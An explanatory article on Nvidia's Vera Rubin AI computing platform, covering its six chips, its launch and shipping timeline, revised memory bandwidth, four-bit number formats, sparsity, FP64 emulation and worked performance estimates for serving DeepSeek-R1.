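# Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform: its six chips and how they work as one rack

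## What the platform is and what it has to compute

Vera Rubin, named after the American astronomer, is Nvidia's computing platform for artificial intelligence. Nvidia announced it as the successor to its Blackwell generation on January 5, 2026, at CES, the consumer electronics show in Las Vegas. Customers use such hardware for training, in which a model learns from data, and for inference, in which the trained model answers requests. Both run mainly on graphics processing units (GPUs), processors that do many simple calculations at once, and the largest models need many GPUs working together.

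The main product is a liquid-cooled rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72. It holds 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs (central processing units, the general-purpose processors of ordinary computers), and software can treat the 72 GPUs as one machine. In its announcement Nvidia (2026) presented the platform as six new chips:

- The Vera CPU runs the control software, prepares data and keeps the GPUs supplied with work.
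- The Rubin GPU does the model's arithmetic.
- The NVLink 6 Switch passes data between the GPUs inside a rack.
- The ConnectX-9 SuperNIC is the network interface through which the GPUs exchange data with other racks.
- The BlueField-4 DPU (data processing unit) takes storage, networking and security work off the CPUs.
- The Spectrum-6 Ethernet Switch connects the racks to one another.

All six chips except Spectrum-6 sit inside the rack. Engineers call the very fast network within a rack the scale-up network, and the slower one between racks the scale-out network. One Vera CPU and two Rubin GPUs share a board, which Nvidia calls a Superchip. Nvidia also sells a smaller product, the HGX Rubin NVL8, a server board with eight Rubin GPUs for machines with x86 CPUs, the type Intel and AMD make.

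### Codesign as a claim

Nvidia credits the platform's gains to "extreme codesign". Kyle Aubrey, the company's director of technical marketing, defined the term in the launch's technical post as designing the GPUs, CPUs, networking, security, software, power delivery and cooling together as a single system, instead of optimizing each in isolation. Outsiders can't easily check how Nvidia's engineers work, but they can test the claim by its results. If designing the parts together helps, the complete rack should perform better than a system of separately designed parts with the same improvements.

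A faster rack is not enough to show that, because its parts are much better and would make it faster anyway. According to Aubrey's peak figures, a Rubin GPU has five times the four-bit arithmetic throughput of a Blackwell GPU for inference, 2.8 times the memory bandwidth and twice the bandwidth to other GPUs. Nvidia's headline claim, up to ten times lower cost per token, is larger than any of these ratios, but newer software or a favorable choice of workload could account for some of the difference.

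Better evidence would come from changing one part and holding the rest fixed, and Nvidia's catalog nearly offers this comparison. The NVL8 board has the same GPU as the NVL72 rack but a different CPU, and its fast network connects eight GPUs instead of 72. If the GPU explained the whole gain, the two systems would perform about equally per GPU. If they didn't, some of the gap would come from the size of the network itself, since a larger fast network helps even if the CPU and cooling weren't designed to go with it.

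### From preview to running racks

- **June 2024.** Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, named Rubin as Blackwell's successor at the Computex trade show in Taipei and gave 2026 as its year.
- **March 2025.** At GTC, Nvidia's developer conference, Huang presented the rack under the name Vera Rubin NVL144 and scheduled it for the second half of 2026.
- **January 5, 2026.** Nvidia launched the platform at CES with its six chips. On March 16 Nvidia added a seventh, the inference accelerator Groq 3 LPX.
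- **June 1, 2026.** CoreWeave (2026), a company that rents out AI hardware, announced that it had a fully validated and operational NVL72, the first at any AI cloud provider. By June 17 racks were on their way to other large providers, as Mujtaba (2026), in *The World's Top Cloud Providers Are Now Getting NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72*, reported.
- **July 21, 2026.** Nvidia gave a more detailed account of the rack and its CPU, which Hsiao (2026), in *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72*, read as a pitch for cheaper AI output more than for a faster chip. Racks were by then running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Oracle, according to Mitchell (2026), in *NVIDIA ramps up Vera Rubin AI system for cloud giants*.
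- **Early September 2026.** Cognition, the developer of the software-engineering agent Devin, brought up its cluster at CoreWeave. It was CoreWeave's first Vera Rubin customer, as Patrizio (2026), in *CoreWeave brings Nvidia Vera Rubin, AI tools to its cloud services*, reported.
- **November 17, 2026.** Nvidia announced, with its results for the quarter to October 25, that the NVL72 "has shipped". Colette Kress, the finance chief, spoke as interim chief executive; Revell (2026), in *Nvidia releases quarterly earnings, suggests future plans after Jensen Huang's resignation*, dates Huang's departure to the week before.

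Vera Rubin brought in $20 billion in Nvidia's third quarter, a little under a fifth of the company's data center revenue, according to Shilov (2026), *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. The number of racks this represents is unknown because Nvidia gave neither a shipment count nor an average price, according to Blackwood (2026), *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*. Deployments continue to spread to smaller providers. The British company Nscale has switched on its first NVL72 servers and expects more in the coming months, according to Telecompaper's *Nscale marks launch of first servers with Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 system*.

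### What "full production" meant

In its January release, Nvidia wrote that Rubin "is in full production" and that partners would have products in the second half of the year. ServeTheHome (2026), a site that covers server hardware, reported from the launch that Nvidia had working chips but was not yet shipping the hardware, and that production would not begin to ramp up until the second half. "Full production" can therefore have meant, at most, that factories had started to make the chips, not that finished racks were leaving factories in volume. Nvidia also warned in the small print that many of the products "remain in various stages".

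Nvidia's later wording supports this reading. In July the company wrote that Vera Rubin "is ramping into full production", which would be odd if the product had been in full production since January. *NVIDIA puts Vera Rubin into production for AI inference* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Nvidia used the phrase again in late August, for the NVL72 together with the Groq accelerator.

The date of first shipment depends on which racks count. Blackwood puts the start of shipments in the quarter that ended on October 25, but CoreWeave had a working rack on June 1. The early summer racks were probably advance units. Nvidia said Nebius, another cloud company, had early access to verify the whole system before customers ran anything on it. The first user of Google's racks, the London startup Ineffable Intelligence, also spoke of early access.

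### Why the NVL144 became the NVL72

Nvidia previewed the rack in 2025 as the NVL144 and launched it in 2026 as the NVL72. The number of GPUs stayed the same, but Nvidia changed how it counted them. Each Rubin GPU is a package, a single unit mounted on the board, containing two large pieces of silicon, called dies, that do the computing. In 2025 Nvidia counted the dies in the rack's 72 packages, which gave 144. At CES in 2026 it went back to counting packages, as it had for the Blackwell rack, whose GPUs also have two dies each.

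The change matters when comparing documents from the two years. Nvidia's peak figure of 50 petaflops per GPU (a petaflop is a million billion operations per second) is for one package, so 72 packages total 3,600 petaflops. Dividing that total by 144 gives 25 petaflops per "GPU", and a reader could wrongly conclude that the chip doubled in speed between preview and launch.

### How a language model produces text

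A language model processes and generates text as tokens, each usually a word or part of one. The model represents each token as a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. The layers multiply the vector by large tables of learned numbers, called weights. When many tokens go through together, their vectors also form a table, or matrix, and the operation becomes a general matrix-matrix multiplication (GEMM). GEMMs make up most of a model's arithmetic, so AI chips devote much of their silicon to them.

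A layer has two main parts. In attention, the model draws on the earlier text. From each token's vector the layer computes a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. To process the newest token, it compares that token's query with the keys of all tokens so far and converts the results into shares that add up to one:

*a*ⱼ = exp(*q*·*k*ⱼ / √*d*) / Σᵢ exp(*q*·*k*ᵢ / √*d*)

Here *d* is the number of entries in a key. The output is the sum of all the value vectors, each multiplied by its share *a*ⱼ. The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so the software stores them in the KV cache instead of computing them again. This saves a great deal of arithmetic, but the GPU has to read the whole cache for every new token.

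The other part of a layer is a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, the layer has many such networks, called experts, and a small routing step picks a few of them for each token. The model can hold far more weights than it uses on any one token, but all the weights must stay in memory because the next token may use different experts.

Inference has two phases. In prefill, the model reads the entire input at once. In decode, it writes the answer one token at a time and cannot start a token until it has finished the previous one. Agents are programs in which a model works through a task in many steps and calls on other software. They increase the demands on both phases because, according to *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* on Nvidia's blog (Koparkar, 2026), the tokens that accumulate at each step become the input to the next, so the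 context keeps growing.

### DeepSeek-R1 as a worked example

CoreWeave ran the first public test of a Vera Rubin rack on DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek has since moved on to V4, but R1 remains a good example because its design is public. R1 has the same structure as DeepSeek-V3. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model with 671 billion parameters (weights) in 61 layers, with 37 billion parameters active for any one token. The first three layers have an ordinary feed-forward network. Each of the other 58 has 256 routed experts, of which eight process any one token, and one shared expert that processes every token.

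How much memory the weights take depends on the number format. In NVFP4, Nvidia's four-bit format, each group of 16 values shares an eight-bit scale factor, which adds half a bit per value:

671 billion × 4.5 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte ≈ 377 GB

A real copy is somewhat larger because engineers usually keep some layers at higher precision. A Rubin GPU has 288 GB of memory, so the model does not fit on a single GPU. The active weights for one token are about 21 GB by the same calculation.

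The KV cache is unusually small for a model of this size. DeepSeek's form of attention compresses the keys and values of each token into 512 numbers per layer and adds 64 that encode the token's position, 576 in all. At one byte each, a context of 100,000 tokens takes:

576 × 61 layers × 100,000 tokens × 1 byte ≈ 3.5 GB

Conventional attention with the same 128 heads (parallel copies of the attention step) and 128 numbers in each key and each value would store 32,768 numbers per token in each layer, so the same context would need about 200 GB. A context of 100,000 tokens is long for a chat but realistic for agents. Mitchell reported in August that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis used that length to test the Vera Rubin system with another model.

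### What limits decode

Either arithmetic or the supply of data can limit a processor's speed, depending on how many operations it performs per byte. According to Aubrey, a Rubin GPU has a peak of 50 petaflops in NVFP4 and can read 22 TB per second from its memory. It therefore has to perform about 2,300 operations on every byte it reads to reach its peak. Using a weight once takes two operations, a multiplication and an addition, and the weight occupies 0.56 bytes, which works out to fewer than four operations per byte.

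Suppose one GPU could hold all of R1 and served a single user. For each new token, it would read 21 GB of weights, which would take about 0.95 milliseconds. The multiplications would take 0.0015 milliseconds at peak speed, so the arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time.

Prefill is usually limited by arithmetic rather than memory bandwidth. With an input of 100,000 tokens, each routed expert receives about 3,100 of them on average (8 of 256 experts process each token), so the GPU can use each weight about 3,100 times after reading it once. This gives about 11,000 operations per byte read, well above the 2,300 needed to keep the chip's arithmetic units busy. Attention adds more arithmetic because every token has to be compared with all the tokens before it. At this length, attention takes more than three times as many operations as the weights do.

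The remedy in decode is to process many users in one batch, so that they share each reading of the weights. Around 640 tokens per weight would be enough to balance the chip's compute and memory bandwidth. But each routed expert in R1 processes only one token in 32, so the batch would have to contain about 20,000 users. A rack does not have enough memory for that many KV caches. Its 72 GPUs have 20.7 TB in total, which leaves room for roughly 5,800 caches of 3.5 GB after one copy of the weights. Each expert would then process about 180 tokens at a time, less than a third of the 640 required.

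Users share the model's weights, but each has a separate cache. When the memory is full, every decode step reads nearly all of it, and reading 288 GB at 22 TB per second takes 13 milliseconds. This limits each user to about 76 tokens per second, however fast the arithmetic, unless the model produces more than one token per step. Speculative decoding makes this possible by using a method that needs little compute to guess several tokens ahead, which the model then checks in one pass. DeepSeek's compression also narrows the gap between memory and arithmetic, since all 128 heads work on the same 576 numbers and together perform roughly 480 operations on each cached byte. That is still far below the 2,300 operations per byte the chip can sustain at four-bit precision, but attention normally runs at higher precision, where arithmetic is slower and takes closer to the same time as reading memory.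 Memory therefore usually limits decode, but not always.

Spreading the model over many GPUs adds memory bandwidth, but the GPUs must then exchange data over the network. Most of the eight experts that a token needs will be on other GPUs. In each of the 58 MoE layers, the token's vector of 7,168 numbers has to go to its experts, and the results have to come back before the next layer can begin. Nvidia calls this all-to-all traffic a critical requirement for running R1 at scale. If the numbers are sent at one byte each and returned at two, as in DeepSeek's own design, each token generates about 10 MB of traffic.

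A fast network can handle the volume of data. The sequence is harder, because each token requires 116 transfers, two for each of the 58 layers, one after another. To give a user 100 tokens per second, the rack has 10 milliseconds per token, or 86 microseconds per transfer, and the reading and arithmetic have to fit into the same 10 milliseconds. Adding GPUs shortens the reading and arithmetic but doesn't reduce the number of transfers.

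## The Rubin GPU: arithmetic and memory

Prefill speed depends mostly on how fast a GPU can multiply, and decode speed on how fast it can read its memory. Rubin is faster than Blackwell at both, but by different factors. The memory speedup is smaller than Nvidia announced at launch, because the company lowered the bandwidth figure in October 2026, months after the first racks began operating.

### What is in the package

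A Rubin GPU consists of twelve components in one package. Two are the compute dies, each close to the reticle limit, which is the largest area that the machine printing circuits onto a silicon wafer can expose at a time, about 26 by 33 millimeters. A bigger processor therefore needs several dies. A link called the NVIDIA High-Bandwidth Interface (NV-HBI) connects Rubin's two compute dies closely enough for software to treat them as one GPU. According to Nvidia's July post on the chip's architecture, the GPU has 336 billion transistors, 1.6 times as many as Blackwell.

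Two smaller dies, or chiplets, handle the GPU's external connections. According to *Vera Rubin*, an analysis by Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026) for the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, one chiplet contains the link to the Vera CPU, and a larger one at the opposite end contains the NVLink connections to the other GPUs. In Blackwell, this circuitry took up space on the compute dies. The other eight components are stacks of HBM4 memory, bringing the total to twelve, the number of chips per GPU in Nvidia's current specification table.

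The compute dies contain 224 streaming multiprocessors (SMs), the units that execute programs. Each SM has 128 CUDA cores, which do ordinary arithmetic on individual numbers, and four Tensor Cores, which multiply small blocks of two matrices in one step. GEMMs run on the GPU's 896 Tensor Cores.

Nvidia groups the SMs into Graphics Processor Clusters around a large L2 cache. The cache keeps recently used data on the chip, where the SMs can reach it much faster than in HBM. A scheduler, the GigaThread Engine, assigns work to the SMs. Another unit, MIG Control, can split the GPU into several smaller ones for separate jobs. The package also has a video decoder, NV-DEC, which is unrelated to the decode phase of inference.

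### How 35 petaflops comes about

The peak rate of a GPU is the number of operations it would perform if every Tensor Core were busy on every clock cycle. Chu and colleagues give the inputs for Rubin in four-bit arithmetic, with each multiply-add again counting as two operations:

224 SMs × 32,768 multiply-adds per cycle × 2 × 2.38 billion cycles per second ≈ 35 PFLOPS

The same calculation for Blackwell gives:

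160 SMs × 16,384 multiply-adds per cycle × 2 × 1.90 billion cycles per second ≈ 10 PFLOPS

The ratio of 3.5 comes from Rubin having 1.4 times as many SMs, each doing twice as much per cycle, at a clock speed 1.25 times as high. Both results are dense rates, which count every multiplication, including those by zero. Nvidia's better-known figure of 50 petaflops is a sparse rate, which assumes the hardware can skip some values.

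The ratio between two chips' peak rates can be a fair guide to the real gain, even though no real program reaches the peak. Blackwell Ultra, the improved version of Blackwell in the GB300 rack, has a peak dense four-bit rate of about 15 petaflops, 50% above Blackwell's. Rubin's peak is 2.3 times as high as Blackwell Ultra's. In a November post in its *Vera Rubin* series, Nvidia reports up to twice the performance of Blackwell Ultra in MLPerf Training v6.1, an industry benchmark that times how long systems take to train a given model. The best result is fairly close to the ratio between the peaks, although training runs also use other number formats.

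### Memory bandwidth, announced and shipped

An HBM4 stack in Rubin is a pile of twelve memory dies with 3 GB each. Eight stacks of 36 GB make 288 GB, the same capacity as in the GB300. HBM is fast mainly because it is wide. Each HBM4 stack exchanges data with the GPU over 2,048 lines at once, twice as many as its predecessor HBM3e, and at launch Nvidia planned for 10.8 billion transfers per second on each line:

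8 stacks × 2,048 bits × 10.8 billion per second ÷ 8 bits per byte ≈ 22 TB/s

The speed per line was the difficult part. The industry standard for HBM4 is 8 gigabits per second, according to TweakTown's *Samsung officially ships HBM4 ready for NVIDIA's next-gen Rubin AI chips*. At that speed, Rubin would have only 16.4 TB/s of bandwidth. Nvidia's first target was below the standard, but the company raised it in September 2025, according to SemiAnalysis' *Another Giant Leap*. Chu and colleagues attribute the higher targets to competition with AMD, whose MI450 accelerator was due to have more bandwidth than Nvidia had planned.

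| Date | Bandwidth per GPU | Speed per line |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 (preview) | 13 TB/s | 6.4 Gb/s |
| September 2025 | 20.5 TB/s | 10 Gb/s |
| January 2026 (launch) | 22 TB/s | 10.8 Gb/s |
| October 2026 (revised specification) | 19.2 TB/s | 9.4 Gb/s, by calculation |

In February 2026, Chu and colleagues wrote that memory makers were having trouble meeting Nvidia's requirements, and expected the first shipments to run at closer to 20 TB/s. Nvidia still gave "up to 22 TB/s" in July, but it may have used the lower figure in its August talk at Hot Chips, a conference on processor design. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports totals of 2 zettaflops (2,000 exaflops) and 800 petabytes per second for a 100-megawatt site. At 50 petaflops per GPU, those totals imply 40,000 GPUs with 20 TB/s each, although rounding could also explain the difference from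 22 TB/s.

By the end of October, Nvidia had "quietly edited" the public specification, as Amir (2026) wrote in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*. The final memory bandwidth is 19.2 TB/s per GPU. The rack's total fell from 1,580 to 1,400 TB/s, while its memory capacity and arithmetic rates stayed the same, as PCWPlus reported in *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait*. The revision also lowered the NVLink bandwidth. SemiAnalysis had correctly predicted a cut but slightly underestimated its size. Rubin's memory bandwidth is now 2.4 times Blackwell's 8 TB/s, down from 2.8 times. The 19.2 TB/s figure is a specified peak, and programs will achieve somewhat less.

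Memory chips alone may not have forced the change. Samsung rates its HBM4 at 11.7 gigabits per second, enough for about 24 TB/s. But Nvidia buys from more than one supplier and needs a single specification that every GPU can meet, so the slowest memory it accepts may have determined the bandwidth figure.

The specifications of the eight-GPU board, the HGX Rubin NVL8, were reduced more. According to PCWPlus, its memory fell from 2.3 to 2 TB and its bandwidth from 176 to 130 TB/s, which leaves about 250 GB and 16 TB/s per GPU. Seven stacks of 36 GB would hold 252 GB, so these GPUs may be using one stack fewer. This makes the board a poorer control for testing Nvidia's codesign claim. If the rack is faster per GPU in decode, part of the gap will come from its 18% higher memory bandwidth per GPU, and not from the larger NVLink network or the Vera CPU.

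### Why decode gains follow the memory

Engineers call the number of operations that a program performs per byte read its arithmetic intensity. A program with intensity *I* on a GPU with peak arithmetic rate *P* and memory bandwidth *B* can run no faster than

min(*P*, *I* × *B*)

The two limits are equal when *I* = *P* ÷ *B*, the balance point. Below it the Tensor Cores wait for data, and above it the memory has time to spare. With dense four-bit arithmetic, the balance points are:

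- Blackwell: 10 PFLOPS ÷ 8 TB/s = 1,250 operations per byte
- Rubin at 22 TB/s: 35 PFLOPS ÷ 22 TB/s ≈ 1,590 operations per byte
- Rubin at 19.2 TB/s: 35 PFLOPS ÷ 19.2 TB/s ≈ 1,820 operations per byte

Work with an intensity below 1,250 operations per byte runs 2.4 times as fast on Rubin as on Blackwell, which is the ratio of their bandwidths. Work above 1,820 runs 3.5 times as fast, the ratio of their arithmetic rates. Between these points, the speedup rises from 2.4 to 3.5. Rubin's higher balance point also makes its Tensor Cores harder to use fully than Blackwell's, and the cut in bandwidth made this worse.

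DeepSeek-R1 with a single user is far down on the memory side. On an imaginary GPU that could hold the whole model, the 20.8 GB of active weights and the 74 billion operations for each token would take:

| | Reading the weights | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell, 8 TB/s | 2.60 ms | 0.0074 ms |
| Rubin, 22 TB/s | 0.95 ms | 0.0021 ms |
| Rubin, 19.2 TB/s | 1.08 ms | 0.0021 ms |

At the final bandwidth, Rubin is 2.40 times as fast as Blackwell, even if the chip reads first and multiplies afterwards. Practically all of the gain comes from HBM4, since a chip with Rubin's memory and Blackwell's arithmetic would be 2.39 times as fast as Blackwell.

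Batching raises the arithmetic intensity, but usually not enough to reach the balance point. In a rack full of 100,000-token KV caches, the roughly 180 tokens per expert give around 640 operations per byte of weights, half of Blackwell's balance point and about a third of Rubin's. The bandwidth cut also raises the time to read a full memory from 13 to 15 milliseconds, which lowers each user's maximum speed from about 76 to 67 tokens per second.

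Prefill performs roughly 11,000 operations per byte of weights, far above either balance point, so it can speed up by the full 3.5 times.

If decode accounts for most of the cost of a token, a factor of about four in the tenfold cost reduction Nvidia claims must come from something other than the GPU's memory.

### Formats that gained less

The factor of 3.5 applies only to four-bit and eight-bit numbers. Nvidia doubled the width of the Tensor Cores for NVFP4 and FP8 but left it unchanged for the 16-bit formats FP16 and BF16. Chu and colleagues take this as a sign that Nvidia expects most training and inference to move to FP8 and FP4. The table compares Rubin with Blackwell using Nvidia's figures. The Blackwell values for FP8 and BF16 are calculated from ratios that Chu and colleagues give.

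| Format | Blackwell | Rubin | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVFP4, dense | 10 PFLOPS | 35 PFLOPS | 3.5 |
| FP8, dense | 5 PFLOPS | 17.5 PFLOPS | 3.5 |
| FP16/BF16, dense | 2.5 PFLOPS | 4 PFLOPS | 1.6 |
| FP32 (32-bit), CUDA cores | 80 TFLOPS | 130 TFLOPS | 1.6 |
| FP64 (64-bit), CUDA cores | 40 TFLOPS | 33 TFLOPS | 0.8 |

More SMs and a faster clock should have raised the BF16 rate by a factor of 1.75, even with the same Tensor Core width. The published increase of 1.6 times may be rounded, or the chip may run at a lower clock in this format.

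The area of a multiplier grows roughly with the square of the number of significant bits it handles, so many four-bit multipliers fit in the space of one 16-bit multiplier. Devoting that area to narrow formats makes sense for a chip that mostly runs language models, as long as the models use those formats.

Models don't run every operation in low precision, and attention is the main exception. Suppose that in R1's prefill of 100,000 tokens, the weights run in NVFP4 and attention, which takes three times as many operations as the weights, runs in BF16. Attention then takes over 90% of the time on both chips, and Rubin finishes the prefill only about 1.7 times as fast as Blackwell, although its headline rate is 3.5 times as high. If attention ran in FP8, Rubin would be the full 3.5 times as fast.

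The number format can even reverse the rule for decode. In FP8, R1's attention performs about 480 operations per cached byte. This is below the balance point of both chips (625 for Blackwell and about 910 for Rubin), so memory bandwidth is the limit and the gain is 2.4 times. In BF16, the balance points drop to about 310 and 210, respectively. Arithmetic becomes the limit, and the gain in this step shrinks to 1.6 times, however fast the memory is.

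### Double precision in several passes

The last row of the table, FP64, matters more to scientists than to AI companies. Simulations of climate, materials or air flow traditionally use this double-precision format, which stores about 16 decimal digits, because small rounding errors can build up over millions of steps. Rubin reaches 33 teraflops in FP64, less than Blackwell's 40 and the 34 of Hopper, the generation before Blackwell. Dividing these rates by the number of SMs and the clock speed gives about 64 double-precision multiply-adds per SM per cycle for Blackwell and about 32 for Rubin, so Nvidia appears to have halved the double-precision hardware in each SM.

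For matrix multiplication Nvidia offers a substitute, emulation, which assembles a precise result from many imprecise multiplications. Long multiplication works the same way. Someone who can only multiply single digits can still work out 47 × 63 by splitting both numbers:

40×60 + 40×3 + 7×60 + 7×3 = 2,400 + 120 + 420 + 21 = 2,961

For matrices, the software splits each FP64 matrix into a sum of matrices whose entries have only a few significant bits, *A* = *A*₁ + *A*₂ + … and *B* = *B*₁ + *B*₂ + …, and uses

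*AB* = Σᵢ Σⱼ *A*ᵢ*B*ⱼ

Each product *A*ᵢ*B*ⱼ is an ordinary low-precision GEMM, which the Tensor Cores compute quickly. The software scales the partial results, adds them at higher precision and leaves out products too small to affect the final digits.

An FP64 number has 53 significant bits and a common FP8 format has four, so a simple scheme splits each number into 14 pieces and, after dropping the negligible products, needs 105 passes. Aubrey gives Rubin's emulated FP64 matrix rate as 200 teraflops. The FP8 peak is about 88 times as high, so if Nvidia uses FP8 for this, its method must need somewhat fewer passes than the simple one. Emulation is still faster than the dedicated FP64 Tensor Cores it replaces, which reached 67 teraflops on Hopper. Blackwell's emulated rate is 150 teraflops.

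Nvidia gives two reasons for this design. According to Aubrey, the highest sustained FP64 performance in production simulation codes often comes from matrix multiplication, which emulation speeds up without taking chip area from AI hardware. In other codes, moving data is usually the bottleneck, so a GPU needs only enough FP64 units to keep up with its memory.

The second part is well supported for simple operations. Multiplying one long list of numbers by a constant and adding it to another takes two operations for every 24 bytes moved, or 0.08 per byte. Rubin can do 1.7 FP64 operations per byte at its final bandwidth, so its FP64 units would be idle about 95% of the time, but it would still be 2.4 times as fast as Blackwell. Rubin's lower peak makes it slower than Blackwell, by up to 18%, only above about four operations per byte, or 33 for each FP64 number read from memory.

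Aubrey's post projects up to a little over three times the performance of Grace Hopper across eight simulation programs. Those projections date from January, when Nvidia still planned for 22 TB/s of memory bandwidth, so programs that depend on bandwidth will now gain less.

Scientific computing users object that the 200 teraflops are available only for large matrix multiplications. Codes that work on grids or on sparse matrices, which consist mostly of zeros, can't use them and are limited to 33 teraflops. Emulation can also be less accurate than FP64 hardware. The entries in a row usually share a scale, so a very small number next to a very large one loses digits unless the software adds more pieces, and each additional piece requires more passes. Users therefore have to check that the result is precise enough for their problem, which was less of a worry when the hardware followed the FP64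 standard for every operation.

Competition makes the objection more pressing for Nvidia. TechSpot's *Nvidia reveals Rubin HPC, a GPU with 50,000+ CUDA cores* (2026) reports that AMD promoted a GPU with far stronger double-precision performance at the Supercomputing 2026 conference in November. Nvidia's marketing has also moved toward the native figure. Its June announcement of Vera Rubin supercomputers put "native double-precision (FP64) performance" first, according to Davison's *Nvidia Vera Rubin delivers supercomputers for science* (2026). An earlier specification table, reprinted in Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin achieves 40 million times more compute in 10 years*, had a separate row for the emulated 200 teraflops, but the current table on Nvidia's product page lists only the native 33.

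### A separate GPU for simulation

On November 16, 2026, at the same conference, Nvidia announced another GPU for the Vera Rubin platform, the Rubin HPC (high-performance computing), which it said would be available in 2028. It will have more than 50,000 CUDA cores, at least 74% more than Rubin's 28,672, and the next generation of NVLink.

Nvidia is aiming the chip at programs that pick a few scattered values out of a very large dataset, do a short calculation and repeat this many times. Most GPUs spend much of that time waiting for data. According to TechSpot, Nvidia describes the chip as a "balanced design", in which data movement grows along with arithmetic. Nvidia also says that new hardware will speed up sparse matrices, sorting and calculations on grids, according to the same report. These include the workloads that FP64 emulation does not help.

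The chip may not settle the argument about double precision, though. *Nvidia Rubin HPC targets scientific simulation* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Nvidia has not disclosed the chip's FP64 rate, memory, power consumption or price. But a company post quoted in *NVIDIA Reveals Rubin HPC GPU With NVLink 7* (Lilly, 2026) advertises "3x the performance of NVIDIA Blackwell". Single-precision arithmetic alone could account for most of that increase. Scaling Rubin's 130 teraflops in FP32 up to 50,000 cores gives about 227 teraflops, or 2.8 times Blackwell's 80. If Nvidia kept Rubin's ratio of FP64 to FP32 hardware, the new chip would reach only about 58 teraflops in double precision, less than 1.5 times Blackwell's rate.

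## Four-bit numbers, sparsity and the 50-petaflop figure

Nvidia's specification table lists Rubin's dense rate of 35 petaflops under training and its sparse rate of 50 under inference, although both describe the same Tensor Cores. The GPU must skip some multiplications to reach 50, and engineers have doubted since the launch that it can do this without making the model's answers worse.

Rubin is 3.5 times as fast as Blackwell in dense arithmetic and 2.5 times as fast in sparse arithmetic. Nvidia claims a fivefold increase by comparing Rubin's 50 sparse petaflops with Blackwell's 10 dense ones, as Chu and colleagues pointed out. Blackwell's sparse rate is 20 petaflops, twice its dense rate.

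One reason training stays dense is that its backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights, multiplies by transposed matrices. The hardware can skip values only along the dimension over which a matrix multiplication adds up its products. *Compression Trinity* (2026) explains that transposing a sparse weight matrix turns its pattern the wrong way for the hardware. Inference avoids this problem because it has no backward pass.

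### NVFP4 and its scale factors

An NVFP4 value consists of a sign bit, two exponent bits and one fraction bit, a layout known as E2M1. It can represent only eight magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Each group of 16 values shares a scale factor that multiplies these magnitudes to fit the data.

Suppose the largest value in a block is 0.75. Dividing it by 6, the largest magnitude available, gives a scale of 0.125. Four of the block's values would then become:

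| Original | Divided by 0.125 | Stored | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | 6 | 0.75 |
| −0.26 | −2.08 | −2 | −0.25 |
| 0.07 | 0.56 | 0.5 | 0.0625 |
| 0.02 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |

One very large value can make the other values in its block much less accurate. If the example block also contained a 12, the scale would be 2, so 0.75 would be rounded to 1 and the other three values to 0. Smaller blocks limit how many values are affected. MXFP4, an open industry standard with the same four-bit values, uses blocks of 32 and allows only powers of two as scales. It needs 4.25 bits per value, compared with 4.5 for NVFP4.

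NVFP4 stores its scales in an eight-bit format called E4M3, whose positive values run from 1/512 to 448. Some matrices need a wider range, so NVFP4 adds a 32-bit scale for the whole matrix. Engineers can calculate this scale in advance for the weights, which don't change. Activations, the numbers that pass from one step of the model to the next, are new for every token, so the software must either find the largest activation in the matrix before converting any, or use an earlier estimate.

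Rubin's Tensor Cores also accept scales in a format called UE5M3. Scales are never negative, so UE5M3 uses E4M3's sign bit as a fifth exponent bit. This raises the largest scale to 61,440 and lowers the smallest to 1/131,072, according to *UE5M3 FP4 Block Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining* (Hu, Luschi and Balanca, 2026). The steps between neighboring scales are no finer than E4M3's, but the wider range usually makes the extra scale for the whole matrix unnecessary.

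The new format makes four-bit arithmetic simpler but not noticeably more accurate. In *VR-SparseQuant*, Khaki, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared NVFP4 with UE5M3 scaling on Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model. They used perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. The original 16-bit model scored 8.05, NVFP4 8.66 and UE5M3 scaling 8.67. *Is Finer Better?* (2026) found that UE5M3 without a matrix-wide scale did as well as E4M3 with one, or better.

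The benefit may be larger in training, where four-bit arithmetic is less stable. Hu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on nearly 190 billion tokens with UE5M3 scales and updated the matrix-wide scale only every 50 steps. The model finished with a lower loss (prediction error) than one trained with Nvidia's NVFP4 recipe, which needs several extra safeguards. But they ran each recipe only once, and because they emulated UE5M3 in software, the experiment does not measure how much time Rubin would save.

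### Two values out of four

With 2:4 sparsity, one of the matrices keeps only two values from each group of four neighbors. The GPU stores those two values and their positions, picks out the matching entries of the other matrix, and so does half as many multiplications.

The effect on the result depends on what it drops. The table multiplies three possible groups of activations by the weights (1, 2, 1, −1) and adds up the products:

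| Activations | Kept | Full result | 2:4 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 0, −2, 0 | 3, −2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3, 0.1, −2, 0.4 | 3, −2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 3, 2, −2.5, 2.2 | 3, −2.5 | 2.3 | 0.5 |

The result is exact if the dropped values were zero, close if they were small, and badly wrong if they were about as large as the others. A real GEMM adds up hundreds or thousands of such groups for each output, so some of the errors cancel.

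Earlier Nvidia chips supported the 2:4 pattern for 16-bit and eight-bit numbers but a different one for four-bit numbers, according to *RT-Lynx* (2026). Blackwell divides eight four-bit values into four adjacent pairs and keeps two of the pairs, which allows six patterns. Rubin keeps any two values in each group of four, which allows 36 patterns over the same eight. Nvidia calls the new format more general, although Blackwell can keep all four values in a group of four and Rubin cannot.

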